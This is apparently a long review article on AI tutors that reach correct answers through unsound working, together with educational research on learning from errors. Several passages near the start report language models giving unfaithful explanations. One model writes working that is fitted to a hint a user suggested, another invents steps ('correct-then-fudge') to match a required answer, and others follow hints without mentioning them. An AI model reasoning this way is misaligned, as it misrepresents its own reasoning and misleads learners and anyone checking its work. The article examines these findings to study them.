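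One of their smaller experiments resembles a student asking "how did you get that?" The task was to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 936 from 467, 55 and 524 (467 + 524 − 55). During training, one version of the model stopped writing steps and gave only the final equation. When the researchers told it to explain its thinking, it got 59 of 100 problems right and its explanations contained 169 flaws. A version that normally wrote out its steps got 98 right, with two flaws. Many of the 169 flaws must have accompanied wrong answers rather than right ones, but asking a model for steps it doesn't normally use is still a poor way to get a good explanation.

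Gai and colleagues also found that early commitment became more common with larger models and harder problems, so size alone may not fix it. On hard versions of the number task, rewarding models for building confidence gradually raised accuracy by 42 percentage points and reduced flawed reasoning by 48.

The mismatch in the 36 + 59 example, where Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 but had used a different method, has a similar origin. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people write, but developed its method for adding through training on the sums themselves. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) supports the part about how the method developed, finding that models handle different digit positions with separate internal circuits.

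The explanation in that case was at least sound, but the same researchers found a worse one. They asked the model to calculate the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and told it they had got 4 by hand. The model divided 4 by 5 internally, wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and multiplied by 5 to get 4. The cosine is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians. When the researchers suggested other answers, the working consistently led to those. Suggesting an answer had no such effect when they asked for the square root of 64, which the model could calculate.

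This is a single case study of an old model, and the tracing method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. But hints affect other models too. *Reasoning for No Reason* describes an experiment in which Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with hints pointing to wrong answers. The models often followed the hints without mentioning them in their reasoning.

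### When the tutor has an answer key

An answer key, meaning a verified answer or full solution that the tutor receives in advance, can put a tutor in much the same position. A key that contains only the final answer protects that answer, but the model still has to supply the steps. Suppose a shirt costs £50 after a 20% discount and the key gives the original price as £62.50. A tutor that wrongly adds 20% to £50 gets £60. It could then find the mistake, or it could add a "£2.50 adjustment" to match the key. In the second case, the student would see a correct price reached by a common misconception.

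*Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (Ikram, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found models forcing answers in this way. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 maths problems with wrong answers and asked it to write the reasoning of a student who had made one plausible mistake. In one problem, Julia has a packet of spoons, gets 5 more, uses 3 and ends up with 12. The model correctly worked out that the packet held 10, but the required wrong answer was 4, so it added a last step, 10 − 6 = 4, although there is no 6 in the problem. The researchers call this pattern "correct-then-fudge".

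Of 26,584 pieces of reasoning, 23.8% received the lowest realism score, which the marking guide reserved for fudged or incoherent working. This figure does not estimate how often tutors produce such working, because another language model did the scoring and the task required a wrong answer, whereas a tutor's answer key is normally right. If the model can solve the problem, its own answer will match a correct key, so it has no need to force its reasoning to fit. The danger is greater when the two answers differ because the model has made a mistake or the key contains a misprint.

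Telling a tutor not to reveal the answer may not stop the answer from shaping its reasoning. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, gave a small model questions with their answers and asked for the reasoning in between. In some trials they also told it not to reveal the answer until the end, as a tutor that gives hints might be told. Less of the answer's wording then appeared in the reasoning, but the model's choice of each next word depended more on the answer. The researchers suggest that the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it. Asking for an outline first, with steps such as "calculate the ratio" and no values filled in, reduced this dependence. The study bears only indirectly on tutoring, because its questions came from general chat and it measured dependence on the answer, not mistakes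 in the steps.

A model has to invent less of its reasoning when the answer key includes an explanation. The tutor instructions in *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) supply a correct explanation along with the correct answer, so the tutor can rephrase existing steps.

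## What do students learn from flawed explanations?

Students can learn from mistakes when they know to look for them. Some teachers set erroneous examples, which are worked solutions containing a deliberate mistake, and ask students to find or explain it. On average, students learn slightly more this way than by studying correct solutions or just solving problems. But a student reading an AI tutor's faulty working doesn't know that it contains a mistake. Studies of people who read false statements that nobody points out are closer to that student's situation, and their results are less encouraging.

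### Mistakes that students know about

*A Framework for Learning From Erroneous Examples and Meta-Analysis of Empirical Research* (2025) pooled 177 results from 42 papers that compared erroneous examples with correct ones or with problem solving. The average benefit of erroneous examples was 0.136 standard deviations. If test scores follow a bell curve, this would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 55th percentile. Students gained more when the materials explained the error, or prompted them to explain it, than when they got no explanation.

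An experiment by Große and Renkl (2007) shows how much this help can matter. University students explained correct and incorrect solutions to probability problems on paper. Hong, Yeo and colleagues later adapted these materials for an experiment reported in *Are There Hidden Costs to Teaching Mathematics with Incorrect Examples?* (2016). The incorrect solutions in that experiment had accurate arithmetic but used the wrong method, such as adding the chances of two events without subtracting the overlap. For example, 13/52 + 4/52 overstates the chance of drawing a heart or a king because it counts the king of hearts twice.

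Students who already knew a fair amount about probability learned more from the incorrect solutions, according to a summary by Di Lonardo Burr, Douglas and colleagues (2020) in *Refuting Misconceptions*. Those who knew little learned from them only when the researchers highlighted the error. Chen, Mitrovic and Mathews (2016) add in *Do Novices and Advanced Students benefit from Erroneous Examples differently?* that the stronger students' gains appeared on problems unlike the ones they had studied, and that highlighting the error made no difference to them.

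*Using example problems to improve student learning in algebra* (Booth, Lange and colleagues, 2013) reports two experiments in classes that used the Algebra I Cognitive Tutor, a rule-based program. The first randomly assigned students to ordinary practice on two-step equations or to one of three versions that added solved examples for them to explain. Explaining examples improved their conceptual understanding. The second experiment compared types of example and found that incorrect ones, alone or mixed with correct ones, may be especially good for conceptual understanding. Chen and colleagues point out that incorrect examples had no such advantage for procedural skill, so a student might understand better why a step is allowed without getting more equations right.

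The benefit can also take time to appear. Di Lonardo Burr and colleagues describe two experiments in which sixth-grade pupils learned decimals with a computer tutor, one by Adams, McLaren and colleagues in 2014 and a repeat with a larger sample by McLaren's group in 2015. In the repeat, some pupils found and corrected errors in finished solutions while others solved the problems themselves, and both groups explained the correct solution. The two groups did about equally well straight after the lessons, but the pupils who had worked on errors did better on a later test. In the first experiment, pupils who worked on errors were also better at judging which of their own test answers were right.

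In *More confusion and frustration, better learning*, however, Richey, Andres-Bray and colleagues (2019) analysed computer logs from an earlier decimals experiment and found that the pupils who studied errors were more confused and frustrated. Pupils who were more confused and frustrated tended to do worse on the tests. Confusion therefore looks like a drawback of studying errors, and probably not the reason it works.

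The experiment most relevant to AI tutors may be one on programming. In *Learning programming from erroneous worked-examples*, Beege, Schneider and colleagues (2021) divided 128 students into four groups, whose example programs contained syntax errors (mistakes in the code's grammar), logic errors, both or neither. Students were fairly good at finding and correcting the syntax errors, and this improved their learning. They rarely found the logic errors, which had no measurable effect on learning. An unsound step in a tutor's working is more like a logic error, because each line can look well formed.

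Several studies have found no benefit from incorrect examples, or even a disadvantage. Di Lonardo Burr and colleagues taught fraction arithmetic to 75 undergraduates, 39 of whom also corrected erroneous examples, and found no significant difference between the groups. Große, one of the two researchers behind the probability experiment, later tested 139 seventh-grade pupils. Those given correct examples did better than those given incorrect ones, both during practice and on the final test (Große, 2018, *Copying allowed*).

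### How much students need to know first

The evidence is mixed on whether weaker students benefit from erroneous examples. Di Lonardo Burr and colleagues describe an experiment in which Heemsoth and Heinze taught sixth-grade pupils to multiply and divide fractions over 11 lessons. Pupils who studied erroneous examples came to understand wrong strategies better, but only those who had started with high scores benefited in their knowledge of fractions. Weaker pupils learned more about fractions from correct examples. In the 2014 decimals experiment, both weak and strong pupils gained. *Evoking learning by examples through reducing misconceptions and highlighting procedures* (Barbieri and Silla, 2023) cites an algebra study in which incorrect examples helped the weaker students most.

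Differences in the materials may explain some of this. Di Lonardo Burr and colleagues summarise a study in which medical students with little prior knowledge did benefit from examples with errors when they received detailed feedback. They also mention a suggestion that weaker students can benefit from comparing an incorrect solution with a correct one. Many of these results fit the idea that students need to understand what is wrong with a step to learn from it, which strong students can often work out themselves but weak students need the lesson to explain.

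Dieterich, Rumann and Rodemer reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 review of 40 studies in mathematics, medicine and science, which the University of Maine at Presque Isle summarises for teachers in *Wrong answers, right learning*. They found that the benefits depended on how the lesson used the errors, what prompts and feedback came with them, how complex the task was and how much students already knew. The university advises teachers to ask questions such as "Why is this step wrong?", explain why the error happened and avoid overwhelming beginners.

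Students can learn from flawed examples without being told where the errors are, or even whether a particular example has one. García Olivares, del Olmo-Muñoz and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing The Impact of Erroneous Examples on Third-Grade Students’ Problem-Solving Proficiency*, told 40 pupils aged 8 and 9 that the solutions on their worksheets might contain errors. The pupils looked for errors and fixed any they found, then solved a similar problem. At the next session they received the full solutions, with the errors highlighted. After six weeks, adjusting for starting scores, they scored higher than 45 pupils who had studied only correct solutions. Each group had only two classes, so differences between the classes could explain some of the result. Still, the study suggests that a general warning can be enough if pupils also have to search for errors and later see the corrections.

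### Why a known mistake can help

Researchers have proposed several explanations for how studying mistakes helps students learn. It may give them "negative knowledge", or knowledge of what doesn't work. Students often have several methods in mind for the same kind of problem, and seeing one fail makes it easier to choose another. Comparing the wrong step with the right one may draw attention to what distinguishes them. Explaining why a step is wrong also makes students think about the rule behind it. Zhang and Fiorella's *An integrated model of learning from errors* gives this kind of self-explanation a central role in how people learn from detecting and correcting their own errors. But *Worked examples with errors* reports a case in which prompts for self-explanation hindered the learning of teachers' diagnostic skills.

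Barbieri and Silla tested two of these explanations with data from 206 algebra students in eleven classes. One group only solved problems, a second explained correct solutions, and a third explained solutions with errors. The fourth studied correct solutions but answered questions about a mistake someone might make. In the original experiment, only the students who saw actual errors became better at solving equations than those who just practised.

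The researchers then looked at the students' practice work and written explanations. All three groups with examples made fewer of the targeted mistakes during practice, which accounted for their better scores on a test of concepts. Students who saw only correct solutions shared this benefit, so it can't be specific to studying errors. But the students who studied errors wrote more about the principles behind the procedures, and this accounted for their advantage over the other two example groups in solving problems. The evidence for this link is weaker than the evidence for the experiment's main result, because students who write good explanations may also be better at algebra for other reasons.

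Making a mistake on purpose seems to work even better than studying someone else's. *Deliberate Erring Improves Far Transfer of Learning More Than Errorless Elaboration* (Wong, 2023) reports three experiments with 120 undergraduates on learning from science texts. In the first, each student wrote deliberately wrong versions of the ideas in one text and then corrected them, and put the ideas in another text into different but correct words. Students remembered more from the text they had got wrong on purpose. In the second experiment, students were also better at applying ideas they had deliberately got wrong to a distant subject, such as using what they had learned about vaccines to answer questions about managing forests.

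In the third experiment, students who made their own errors still did better than those who spotted and corrected the same errors made by other students. The students failed to recognise the benefit, even after taking the test. Wong's results come from science texts at one university, so they may not apply to mathematical methods. But they suggest that students benefit from what they do with an error, and that seeing one adds little by itself.

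Ordinary, unplanned mistakes can help too, if they are then corrected. Mera, Rodríguez and Marin-Garcia (2021), in *Unraveling the benefits of experiencing errors during learning*, and Metcalfe and colleagues (2024) both include that condition when they summarise earlier experiments. But García Olivares and colleagues cite a 2017 review in which Metcalfe warned that seeing other people's errors could impair learning. A tutor's faulty step is someone else's error, and the student gets no correction if nobody notices it.

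### Mistakes that nobody points out

Psychologists have mostly studied uncorrected errors of fact. In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) had people read short stories that contained information about the real world, then take a general knowledge test. The readers used information from the stories to answer the questions, even when it contradicted fairly well-known facts.

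In Marsh and Fazio's *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), warning students that the stories might contain errors did not make them rely on the stories any less. Easier stories, written for sixth-grade readers, made no difference either, though they should have left students more attention for spotting errors. Only making readers check for errors after every sentence helped. Even then, according to a summary by Dreyer (2013), about 5% of the errors that readers had noticed turned up in their test answers.

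Knowing the truth beforehand may not protect people either. *Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013) reports that people picked up false facts equally often whether or not they had known the correct ones. This happened even with questions they had earlier answered correctly with the highest confidence. If the same is true of methods, a student who learned the right rule last term could still pick up a wrong one.

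Arcos, Hausman and Storm (2023), in *The Potential Benefits of Truth Checking as a Learning Activity*, cite four earlier studies in which people took in less false information when they checked whether statements were true. But they note that some of these studies used facts that people mostly knew already. Students usually come to a tutor for something they don't know, which makes checking harder.

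Repetition adds to the difficulty, because people tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, even when they know enough to judge it. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, and usually explain it by saying that familiar statements are easier to process and so seem more credible. Hong and colleagues describe a 1996 experiment by Brown and Nix that tested whether labelling statements as true or false prevents the effect. People remembered each statement's label after a week, but after a month they rated all the repeated statements as truer, including the ones labelled false.

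People can also remember a correction and still rely on the false information, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In an experiment by Johnson and Seifert (1994), people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. According to an early report, a closet had held paint and gas cylinders, but according to a later correction, the closet was empty. Many readers who could recall the correction still used the paint and gas to explain features of the fire. They had built their account of the fire around the false detail, and the correction offered nothing to replace it. If the same is true of methods, telling students that an earlier explanation was wrong would help them less than also teaching them the right method.

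### From facts to methods

Hong and colleagues looked for these memory effects in worked solutions, where the error is in a method rather than a fact. They analysed results from 31 undergraduates, who each studied eight solutions to probability problems, four of them wrong. The undergraduates were told that other students had written the solutions, and rated each one from 1 (definitely incorrect) to 7 (definitely correct).

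Students rated the wrong solutions 4.19 on average, just on the "correct" side of the midpoint. After the researchers told them which solutions were wrong, the average fell to 2.52. A week later it had risen to 3.09, so the effect of the correction had partly worn off. But when the students solved new problems, they seldom used the wrong methods, and they did not use them significantly more often after a week.

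Hong and colleagues suggest a good reason why methods might be safer than facts. Knowing that Oslo is not the capital of Finland doesn't help a student work out who invented the radio, but a student who learns the right way to combine two probabilities can reject any number of wrong solutions without remembering which ones the teacher marked as wrong. This protection depends on learning the right method, however, and the students in this experiment solved only 60% of the new problems on the first day and 54% a week later. A student whose first lesson on a topic is a tutor's faulty working may have no right method to compare it with.

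The experiment also offers only limited reassurance about unannounced errors. Every student received a correction within minutes of studying the wrong solutions. All of them saw both correct and incorrect solutions, so the results can't show whether seeing the wrong methods made anyone more likely to use them. The test a week later may also have come too soon, since the effect of Brown and Nix's labels lasted a week but not a month.

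Some of the findings about facts probably carry over to methods. Readers often fail to check what they read, and a faulty rule repeated in several explanations may come to look familiar and therefore right. A method has a safeguard that an isolated fact lacks, because the student will use it on other problems, where it may produce visibly wrong answers. But each use that happens to give a right answer is also practice in the wrong method. How these influences balance out is an open question.

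The logic errors that students missed in Beege and colleagues' study did no measurable harm, but the task included finding and correcting errors, which gave students a reason to distrust what they read. None of these experiments gave students unsound working with right answers, left it uncorrected and then tested them on new problems. A direct test would give two groups the same exercises and correct answers, with sound working for one group and unsound working for the other. Both would then take a transfer test before the researchers revealed and corrected the errors. Experiments with AI explanations come closer to this design.

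### The same mistake in two lessons

A sound way to solve (x + 3)(2 − x) = 4 is to multiply out the brackets and rearrange the result as (x − 1)(x + 2) = 0. If two numbers multiply to make zero, at least one of them must be zero, so x is 1 or −2.

In an unsound solution, the first step is to infer from the original equation that one of the brackets must be 4 because their product is 4. If x + 3 = 4, then x = 1, and if 2 − x = 4, then x = −2. Both answers are right, but the first step is wrong because two numbers can multiply to 4 without either being 4, as in 2 × 2. The shortcut works here because the brackets always add up to 5, so whenever one is 4 the other is 1. With 6 on the right-hand side, the shortcut gives 3 and −4, but the correct answers are 0 and −1.

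Suppose a teacher uses the unsound solution as an erroneous example. On the worksheet, she attributes it to an invented student called Sam and notes that Sam's answers are right but one step is not valid. A student reading it now has a reason to question each line, and may think of 2 × 2 when she reads that one bracket must be 4. The teacher asks the student to explain why the rule works for zero but not for 4, then shows her the sound solution. The student tries Sam's shortcut on the version with 6 and sees it fail. By the end, she has a method that works and knows how to recognise a similar one that doesn't.

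Suppose an AI tutor presents the same lines to a student as its own solution. The answers match the back of the book. A careful student might also substitute them into the equation and would find that both work, since x = 1 gives 4 × 1 = 4 and x = −2 gives 1 × 4 = 4. But neither check tests the claim that one bracket must be 4. Like the people reading stories, the student has taken in a false statement without being told it is false.

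If the tutor had used the shortcut on the version with 6, the same check would have exposed the error. Substituting x = 3 gives 6 × (−1) = −6 instead of 6, which gives a student reason to go back through the working. With 4 on the right-hand side, the answers are correct and pass the check, so the student has no such reason.

The student may meet the version with 6 later, in homework or a test, and get it wrong. She may suspect a slip in her arithmetic before the rule, since the rule came with two answers that she checked herself. She may also misjudge whether she needs to review the topic. Prinz-Weiß and Röhm, discussing how students learn from texts, note that those with more misconceptions tend to understand and transfer less, and to judge their own understanding less accurately.

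## What happens when the AI's explanation is wrong?

In several experiments, people received correct answers from an AI with faulty explanations. This is closer to a student's situation with an AI tutor than reading stories or studying worksheets. There was less harm than some of the abstracts suggest, and people usually still learned from the correct answers. But in the most relevant experiment, people who read wrong explanations described what they had learned less well than people who saw only the answers. All of the experiments were short, and none tested whether school students pick up an unsound method and use it on new problems.

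### Correct labels with wrong reasons

Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Don’t be Fooled*, asked 186 adults in the United States to sort pictures of buildings into three architectural styles. The results cover 160 of them, after exclusions for reasons such as not finishing or just clicking through. Everyone first read a short description of each style. Art Nouveau has curving, natural shapes, Art Deco has angular lines that point upwards, and Georgian buildings are symmetrical and often have a fan-shaped window over the door. Participants then classified six buildings alone, twelve with whatever help their group received, and another six alone.

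One group of 40 had no help from AI. The other three groups saw a correct label from OpenAI's GPT-4o for each of the twelve buildings. One of these groups saw only the label, one also saw a correct explanation, and one also saw an incorrect explanation. To produce the incorrect explanations, the researchers asked the model to classify the building and then justify its choice misleadingly, using features visible in the picture. For example, an explanation might cite a feature typical of Art Deco as the reason for calling a building Art Nouveau.

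| Help with the twelve buildings | Accuracy before | Accuracy with help | Accuracy alone afterwards | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2% | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Correct label only | 51.7% | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Correct label and correct explanation | 58.8% | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Correct label and incorrect explanation | 52.1% | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

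Guessing would give about 33% accuracy. The "before" column comes from subtracting each group's published improvement from its final score.

On the final test, people who had read incorrect explanations scored 9.2 points lower than those who had read correct ones. The p-value was .085 after correcting for multiple comparisons. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the explanations made no difference, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below .05. Spitzer and colleagues nevertheless called the gap significant in their preprint and counted it as support for their hypothesis that wrong explanations leave people less able to do the task.

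The correction also looks lenient. The researchers made three comparisons but only doubled the uncorrected value of .043. For the written descriptions, they followed the standard procedure and tripled the smallest of the three values. Doing the same here would give about .13.

In the journal version, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) reinterpret the same numbers, calling the gap a "trend" and accepting that the data do not support the hypothesis. But they still claim in the abstract that incorrect explanations impaired people's ability to do the task. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) repeats this claim, citing the experiment as finding that incorrect explanations made people worse at the task on their own.

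The starting scores weaken the claim further. Before reading any explanations, the group given correct ones was, by chance, 6.7 points ahead of the group given incorrect ones. The first group then improved by 13.7 points and the second by 11.2. That 2.5-point difference amounts to about one more correct building for every seven people on a six-building test. But the experiment was too small to rule out a larger effect. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in improvement runs from 17 points worse with incorrect explanations to 12 points better.

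Comparing only final scores, wrong explanations removed the benefit of explaining, but it isn't clear that there was a benefit. People given correct explanations finished 7 points above those who saw only labels, and people given incorrect ones finished 2 points below. However, the label-only group improved by 13.8 points, just as much as the group given correct explanations.

It is fairly clear that people learned from the correct labels even when the explanations were wrong. Those shown incorrect explanations finished 12 points above the group without AI, whose accuracy had fallen slightly. Their change in accuracy was 14 points better than that group's, a difference that just missed significance (p = .061).

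The journal version also argues that wrong explanations harm what people retain, because this group's accuracy fell the most once the AI was gone. It fell by 22.7 points, compared with 22.5 for people who had seen only labels and 20.0 for those who had seen correct explanations. The first two figures are practically the same. Accuracy should also fall whenever people lose correct labels they had been seeing, so the fall mostly measures the loss of that help.

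The last column of the table gives the best evidence of harm. After the final test, people described each style in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions from 0 to 5. Its scores agreed well with those of two human markers. People who had read incorrect explanations scored 54.6%, significantly lower than the 62.4% for those who had seen only labels (p = .046). They also scored lower than the other two groups, but not significantly.

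These scores partly reflect how well people remembered the text they had read at the start. One of the highest-scoring sample answers in the preprint repeats much of that text's wording. The results would still worry a teacher, because people who had read wrong reasons were worse than those who had read no reasons at saying what made a building Georgian or Art Deco, even though both groups classified new buildings about equally well. A test that marked only the final answers would not have shown this difference.

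A wrong explanation could do more damage in mathematics. People can learn from twelve correctly labelled buildings without an explanation, by comparing the pictures and noticing what the Georgian ones have in common. A student learns much less about how to solve the next algebra problem from twelve correct answers, and so depends more on the working. People in this experiment could also reread the correct descriptions while the AI was helping them, which a student with an AI tutor may not be able to do.

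However, every explanation this group read was wrong, whereas a good tutor would give mostly sound ones. Fewer faults should mean less exposure to wrong ideas, but they could also be harder to notice. Spitzer and colleagues therefore recommend testing mixtures of correct and incorrect explanations. They also point out that the session took about 15 minutes, so it can't show the effects of relying on faulty explanations for months.

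### When a bad reason spoils a good answer

A wrong explanation can also lead people to reject a correct answer. In the buildings experiment, the AI labelled all twelve buildings correctly, so anyone who copied its labels would have scored 100%. People given correct explanations scored 92.5%, while those given incorrect explanations scored 86.0%, a significant difference (p = .021). Some people evidently read a poor reason for a correct label and chose another style. The effect was modest, though, since people who saw only the labels scored 87.9%.

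Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024), in *Explanations considered harmful*, looked for the same effect in logic puzzles. They had 22 master's students in artificial intelligence solve 19 puzzles with help from an imitation of ChatGPT that gave replies the researchers had prepared. The AI's answer and explanation were both right for seven puzzles and both wrong for six. For the other six, the answer was right but the explanation was misleading. In one of these, students had to find the word that didn't belong in a list. The AI correctly picked "flowers", but explained that the other words were colours, when they were names of flowers.

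The students gave fewer correct answers when the right answer came with a misleading explanation than when the explanation was correct. If one score were picked at random from each condition, the score with correct explanations would be higher about 79% of the time. The two conditions used different puzzles, which could have distorted the comparison, but the puzzles with misleading explanations were easier.

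The students' confidence in their answers did not differ significantly between the two conditions (p = .086). Cabitza and colleagues take this as support for the idea that students didn't realise the explanations were misleading. That support is weak, because a test with only 22 people could easily have missed a real difference in confidence. The p-value is also almost identical to the .085 that Spitzer and colleagues treated as evidence of an effect in their preprint.

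The idea that students failed to notice the faulty reasoning has another problem. The AI's answer was right, so a student who believed the explanation and followed the advice would have got the puzzle right. The extra mistakes must have come from students who chose a different answer. Some of them probably did so because the explanation looked wrong, even if they couldn't say why. The confidence ratings don't show whether this happened, because students rated their own final answer and not the AI's explanation.

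Misleading explanations seemed to hurt the least accurate quarter of students more than the most accurate quarter. This is weak evidence, because there were only 22 students, so each quarter had five or six. The researchers also sorted students by their accuracy in the experiment itself, so students hurt most by the misleading explanations were more likely to end up in the bottom quarter.

In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024) gave people an AI's help in identifying birds, sometimes with explanations that did not fit the pictures. According to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, the incorrect explanations lowered accuracy, particularly among non-experts. This is worrying for tutoring because students are usually novices in the subjects they ask about.

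Neither the puzzle experiment nor the bird study tested what people could do after the help was removed. Accepting a right answer along with a bad reason for it may be worse for a learner than rejecting the answer, because nothing then prompts the student to look at the problem again. A student who rejects the answer will see in the back of the book that the tutor was right, and so has a reason to recheck the problem.

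### Learning despite wrong feedback

In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) had 252 learners work through twelve mathematics problems on an online tutoring platform, with feedback written by a language model. The feedback always contained errors for one group, half the time for a second and never for a third, while a fourth group got no feedback. Learners whose feedback was always right improved significantly but, surprisingly, so did those whose feedback was always wrong. Both groups improved significantly more than learners without feedback.

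The researchers suggest that learners noticed the errors and had to think harder. Those whose feedback was always wrong were more confused than learners without feedback and spent longer on the problems. Learners also rated feedback as less accurate when it contained more errors, and those who knew more at the start were better at recognising faulty feedback. In *AI and learning*, Meyer (2025), one of the researchers, writes that students can learn from faulty feedback if they notice the mistakes, but calls the results initial.

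This account is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly. The researchers did not assign some learners to spend more time or to check the feedback, so the extra time could have reflected confusion that didn't help them learn. In the decimals experiment described earlier, pupils who were more confused tended to do worse.

The group whose feedback was wrong half the time may matter most for schools, since real tutors make mistakes only some of the time. Steinbach and colleagues report no significant improvement for this group. That fits their account, because learners who keep getting nonsense will soon stop trusting it, while those who get a mixture have to judge each piece of feedback separately. But this result could also be due to chance. With about 63 learners in each group, one group can fail to show a significant improvement without differing reliably from the others.

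The test was also a weak measure of whether learners had understood a method, because it used the same questions before and after the feedback. Practice alone can't explain the results, since learners without feedback also saw the questions twice and improved less. But learners who remembered a question and had since worked out its answer would get it right the second time, even if they couldn't solve a similar problem. A transfer test, which uses new problems that require the same method, would have distinguished these learners from those who understood the method.

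The published abstract also contradicts itself about whether learners found the feedback useful. It first reports that learners whose feedback was always wrong rated it more useful than the groups with fewer errors did, but later that usefulness ratings fell as errors increased. The second claim fits better with the accuracy ratings and with Meyer's remark that motivation probably declines as mistakes accumulate, so the first may be a slip. Until the researchers clear this up, the experiment is not reliable evidence that students like or dislike wrong feedback.

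Steinbach and colleagues leave separating different types of error to future research, so their results can't show what happens when faulty feedback leads to a right answer. Learners who get a right answer would have less reason to make the extra effort that the researchers think helped in this study. Detecting errors is also central to *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025), which studied how learners handle factual errors in a chatbot's replies.

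### An AI "peer" that knew the answers

A physics experiment comes closer to the case of right answers with faulty explanations. In *From Intuition to Understanding*, Weijers, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied 165 students on an introductory university course and got usable results from 141. The students took a multiple-choice test on forces and motion whose wrong options matched common misconceptions. For each question they got wrong, half the students discussed the physics with GPT-4o, while the others discussed a famous physicist with it. Everyone then took a second test with different questions on the same ideas.

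Students who had discussed the physics improved from 50.7% on the first test to 73.2% on the second, while the others improved from 51.5% to 62.7%. The 10.5-point difference in second-test scores is good evidence that the conversations helped, at least on a test taken immediately afterwards.

The AI got 59% of the questions right when the researchers had it answer the first test by itself. The conversations, however, used the answer-key arrangement described earlier, in which the AI's instructions included the correct option for the question under discussion, along with the student's choice and reasoning.

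Six physics graduate students read all 822 conversations to judge the AI's explanations. The AI explained the main idea clearly in about 55% of conversations, touched on it in 25%, missed it in 9% and got it wrong in 11%. Almost 20% contained at least one definite physics error, and 36% contained at least one ambiguous or misleading statement. For example, the AI might say a sled travels in a straight line "for a moment" when it would do so for much longer. The students who used the AI rated 91% of the conversations as fairly or very helpful.

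Weijers and colleagues then matched each conversation to the question on the second test that covered the same idea. Students were about equally likely to get that question right whether the AI had explained the idea clearly, missed it or explained it wrongly. The researchers suggest that thinking about and discussing the problem helped students more than the content of the AI's explanation did.

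This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the quality of the explanation is unimportant. The AI got the main idea wrong in only about 90 conversations, so the comparison could easily miss a difference of 10 percentage points in how often students answered correctly. That is about as large as the whole benefit of talking to the AI. The graders also thought that in 6% of conversations the student accepted the explanation and appeared to learn the idea incorrectly. Only one grader read each conversation, so we can't tell how much another would have agreed.

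The researchers also didn't randomly assign students to get poor explanations. The graders noticed that the AI was more likely to give poor explanations when students asked probing questions. If stronger students ask more such questions, they would get more bad explanations and still do well on the test, which would hide any harm. The bias could also run the other way, because the AI may have made more mistakes on difficult topics, where students would do worse anyway. Only an experiment that assigns good and bad explanations at random can settle this.

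The researchers also introduced the AI to students as a fallible "peer" and warned that it could answer up to 40% of questions wrongly. A similar warning may have helped the primary pupils who looked for mistakes in their worksheets, and this one may have made the physics students more careful. Both groups in the experiment received the warning, so the experiment didn't measure its effect. A school that presents its AI tutor as an authority should not assume that its students will be equally unaffected by bad explanations.

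### The missing experiment

None of these experiments gave school students right answers with faulty reasoning and later tested them on new problems. The buildings experiment used correct answers and randomly assigned explanations, but its participants were adults, and they could learn the task from the answers alone. The physics experiment took place in a real course but didn't randomly assign good and bad explanations. Neither included a delayed test. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* adds that earlier experiments compared correct explanations with incorrect ones, and so couldn't show how much harm a partly wrong explanation does. AI tutors often give partly wrong explanations, with one invalid step among several valid ones.

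The test proposed earlier would give one group of students sound working and another group unsound working, and researchers should assign students to the groups at random. They could make the test more realistic by giving the second group mostly sound solutions with a few unsound ones mixed in. They could also add a third group that sees only the answers. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether occasionally unsound working is still better than none, which matters to any school deciding whether to use a tutor.

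The transfer test should use problems on which the unsound method gives a recognisable wrong answer. Few students would simplify 13/39 to 1/9, for example, unless they had learned to cross out matching digits. Recording such answers separately would show whether students had learned the tutor's rule or were just doing badly in general. Asking students to explain their methods would also help, since the written descriptions gave the clearest sign of harm in the buildings experiment.

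The experiment would also need more people than the earlier ones had. Judging from the published test results, individual scores in the buildings experiment had a standard deviation of about 24 points. With that much variation, an experiment needs about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 9 points. Spitzer and colleagues had 40 in each, so their chance was roughly 40%. A longer test would help too, because a score based on six buildings depends heavily on luck.

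Delaying the test creates an ethical problem, because some children would spend weeks believing a false rule. Researchers could reduce the harm by inventing some mathematics outside the curriculum, such as a new operation on pairs of numbers, and teaching an unsound shortcut for it. The false rule would then not interfere with what students learn about fractions, and researchers could explain the error after the final test. Students would have no earlier knowledge to help them spot the error, as is true of many who ask a tutor about a new topic.

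## Can students notice the errors?

Students often miss errors in an AI's explanations, especially when the topic is new to them. How often they do so depends heavily on the task. Learners in one experiment had about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot's errors, while engineering students in another rejected 92% of the wrong solutions. Neither experiment tested right answers with faulty reasoning. The closest evidence on those comes from older research on mathematical proofs, where first-year undergraduates did about as well as chance.

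### A statistics chatbot with planted errors

Li and colleagues built a chatbot that taught introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual mistakes about the topic a learner was studying. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a press release from Li's university, 177 college students and adult learners worked through practice problems and asked the chatbot for help when they wanted it. They could also use an online textbook and search engines. A button under every reply let them report a problem, and the researchers offered a small bonus to encourage reports.

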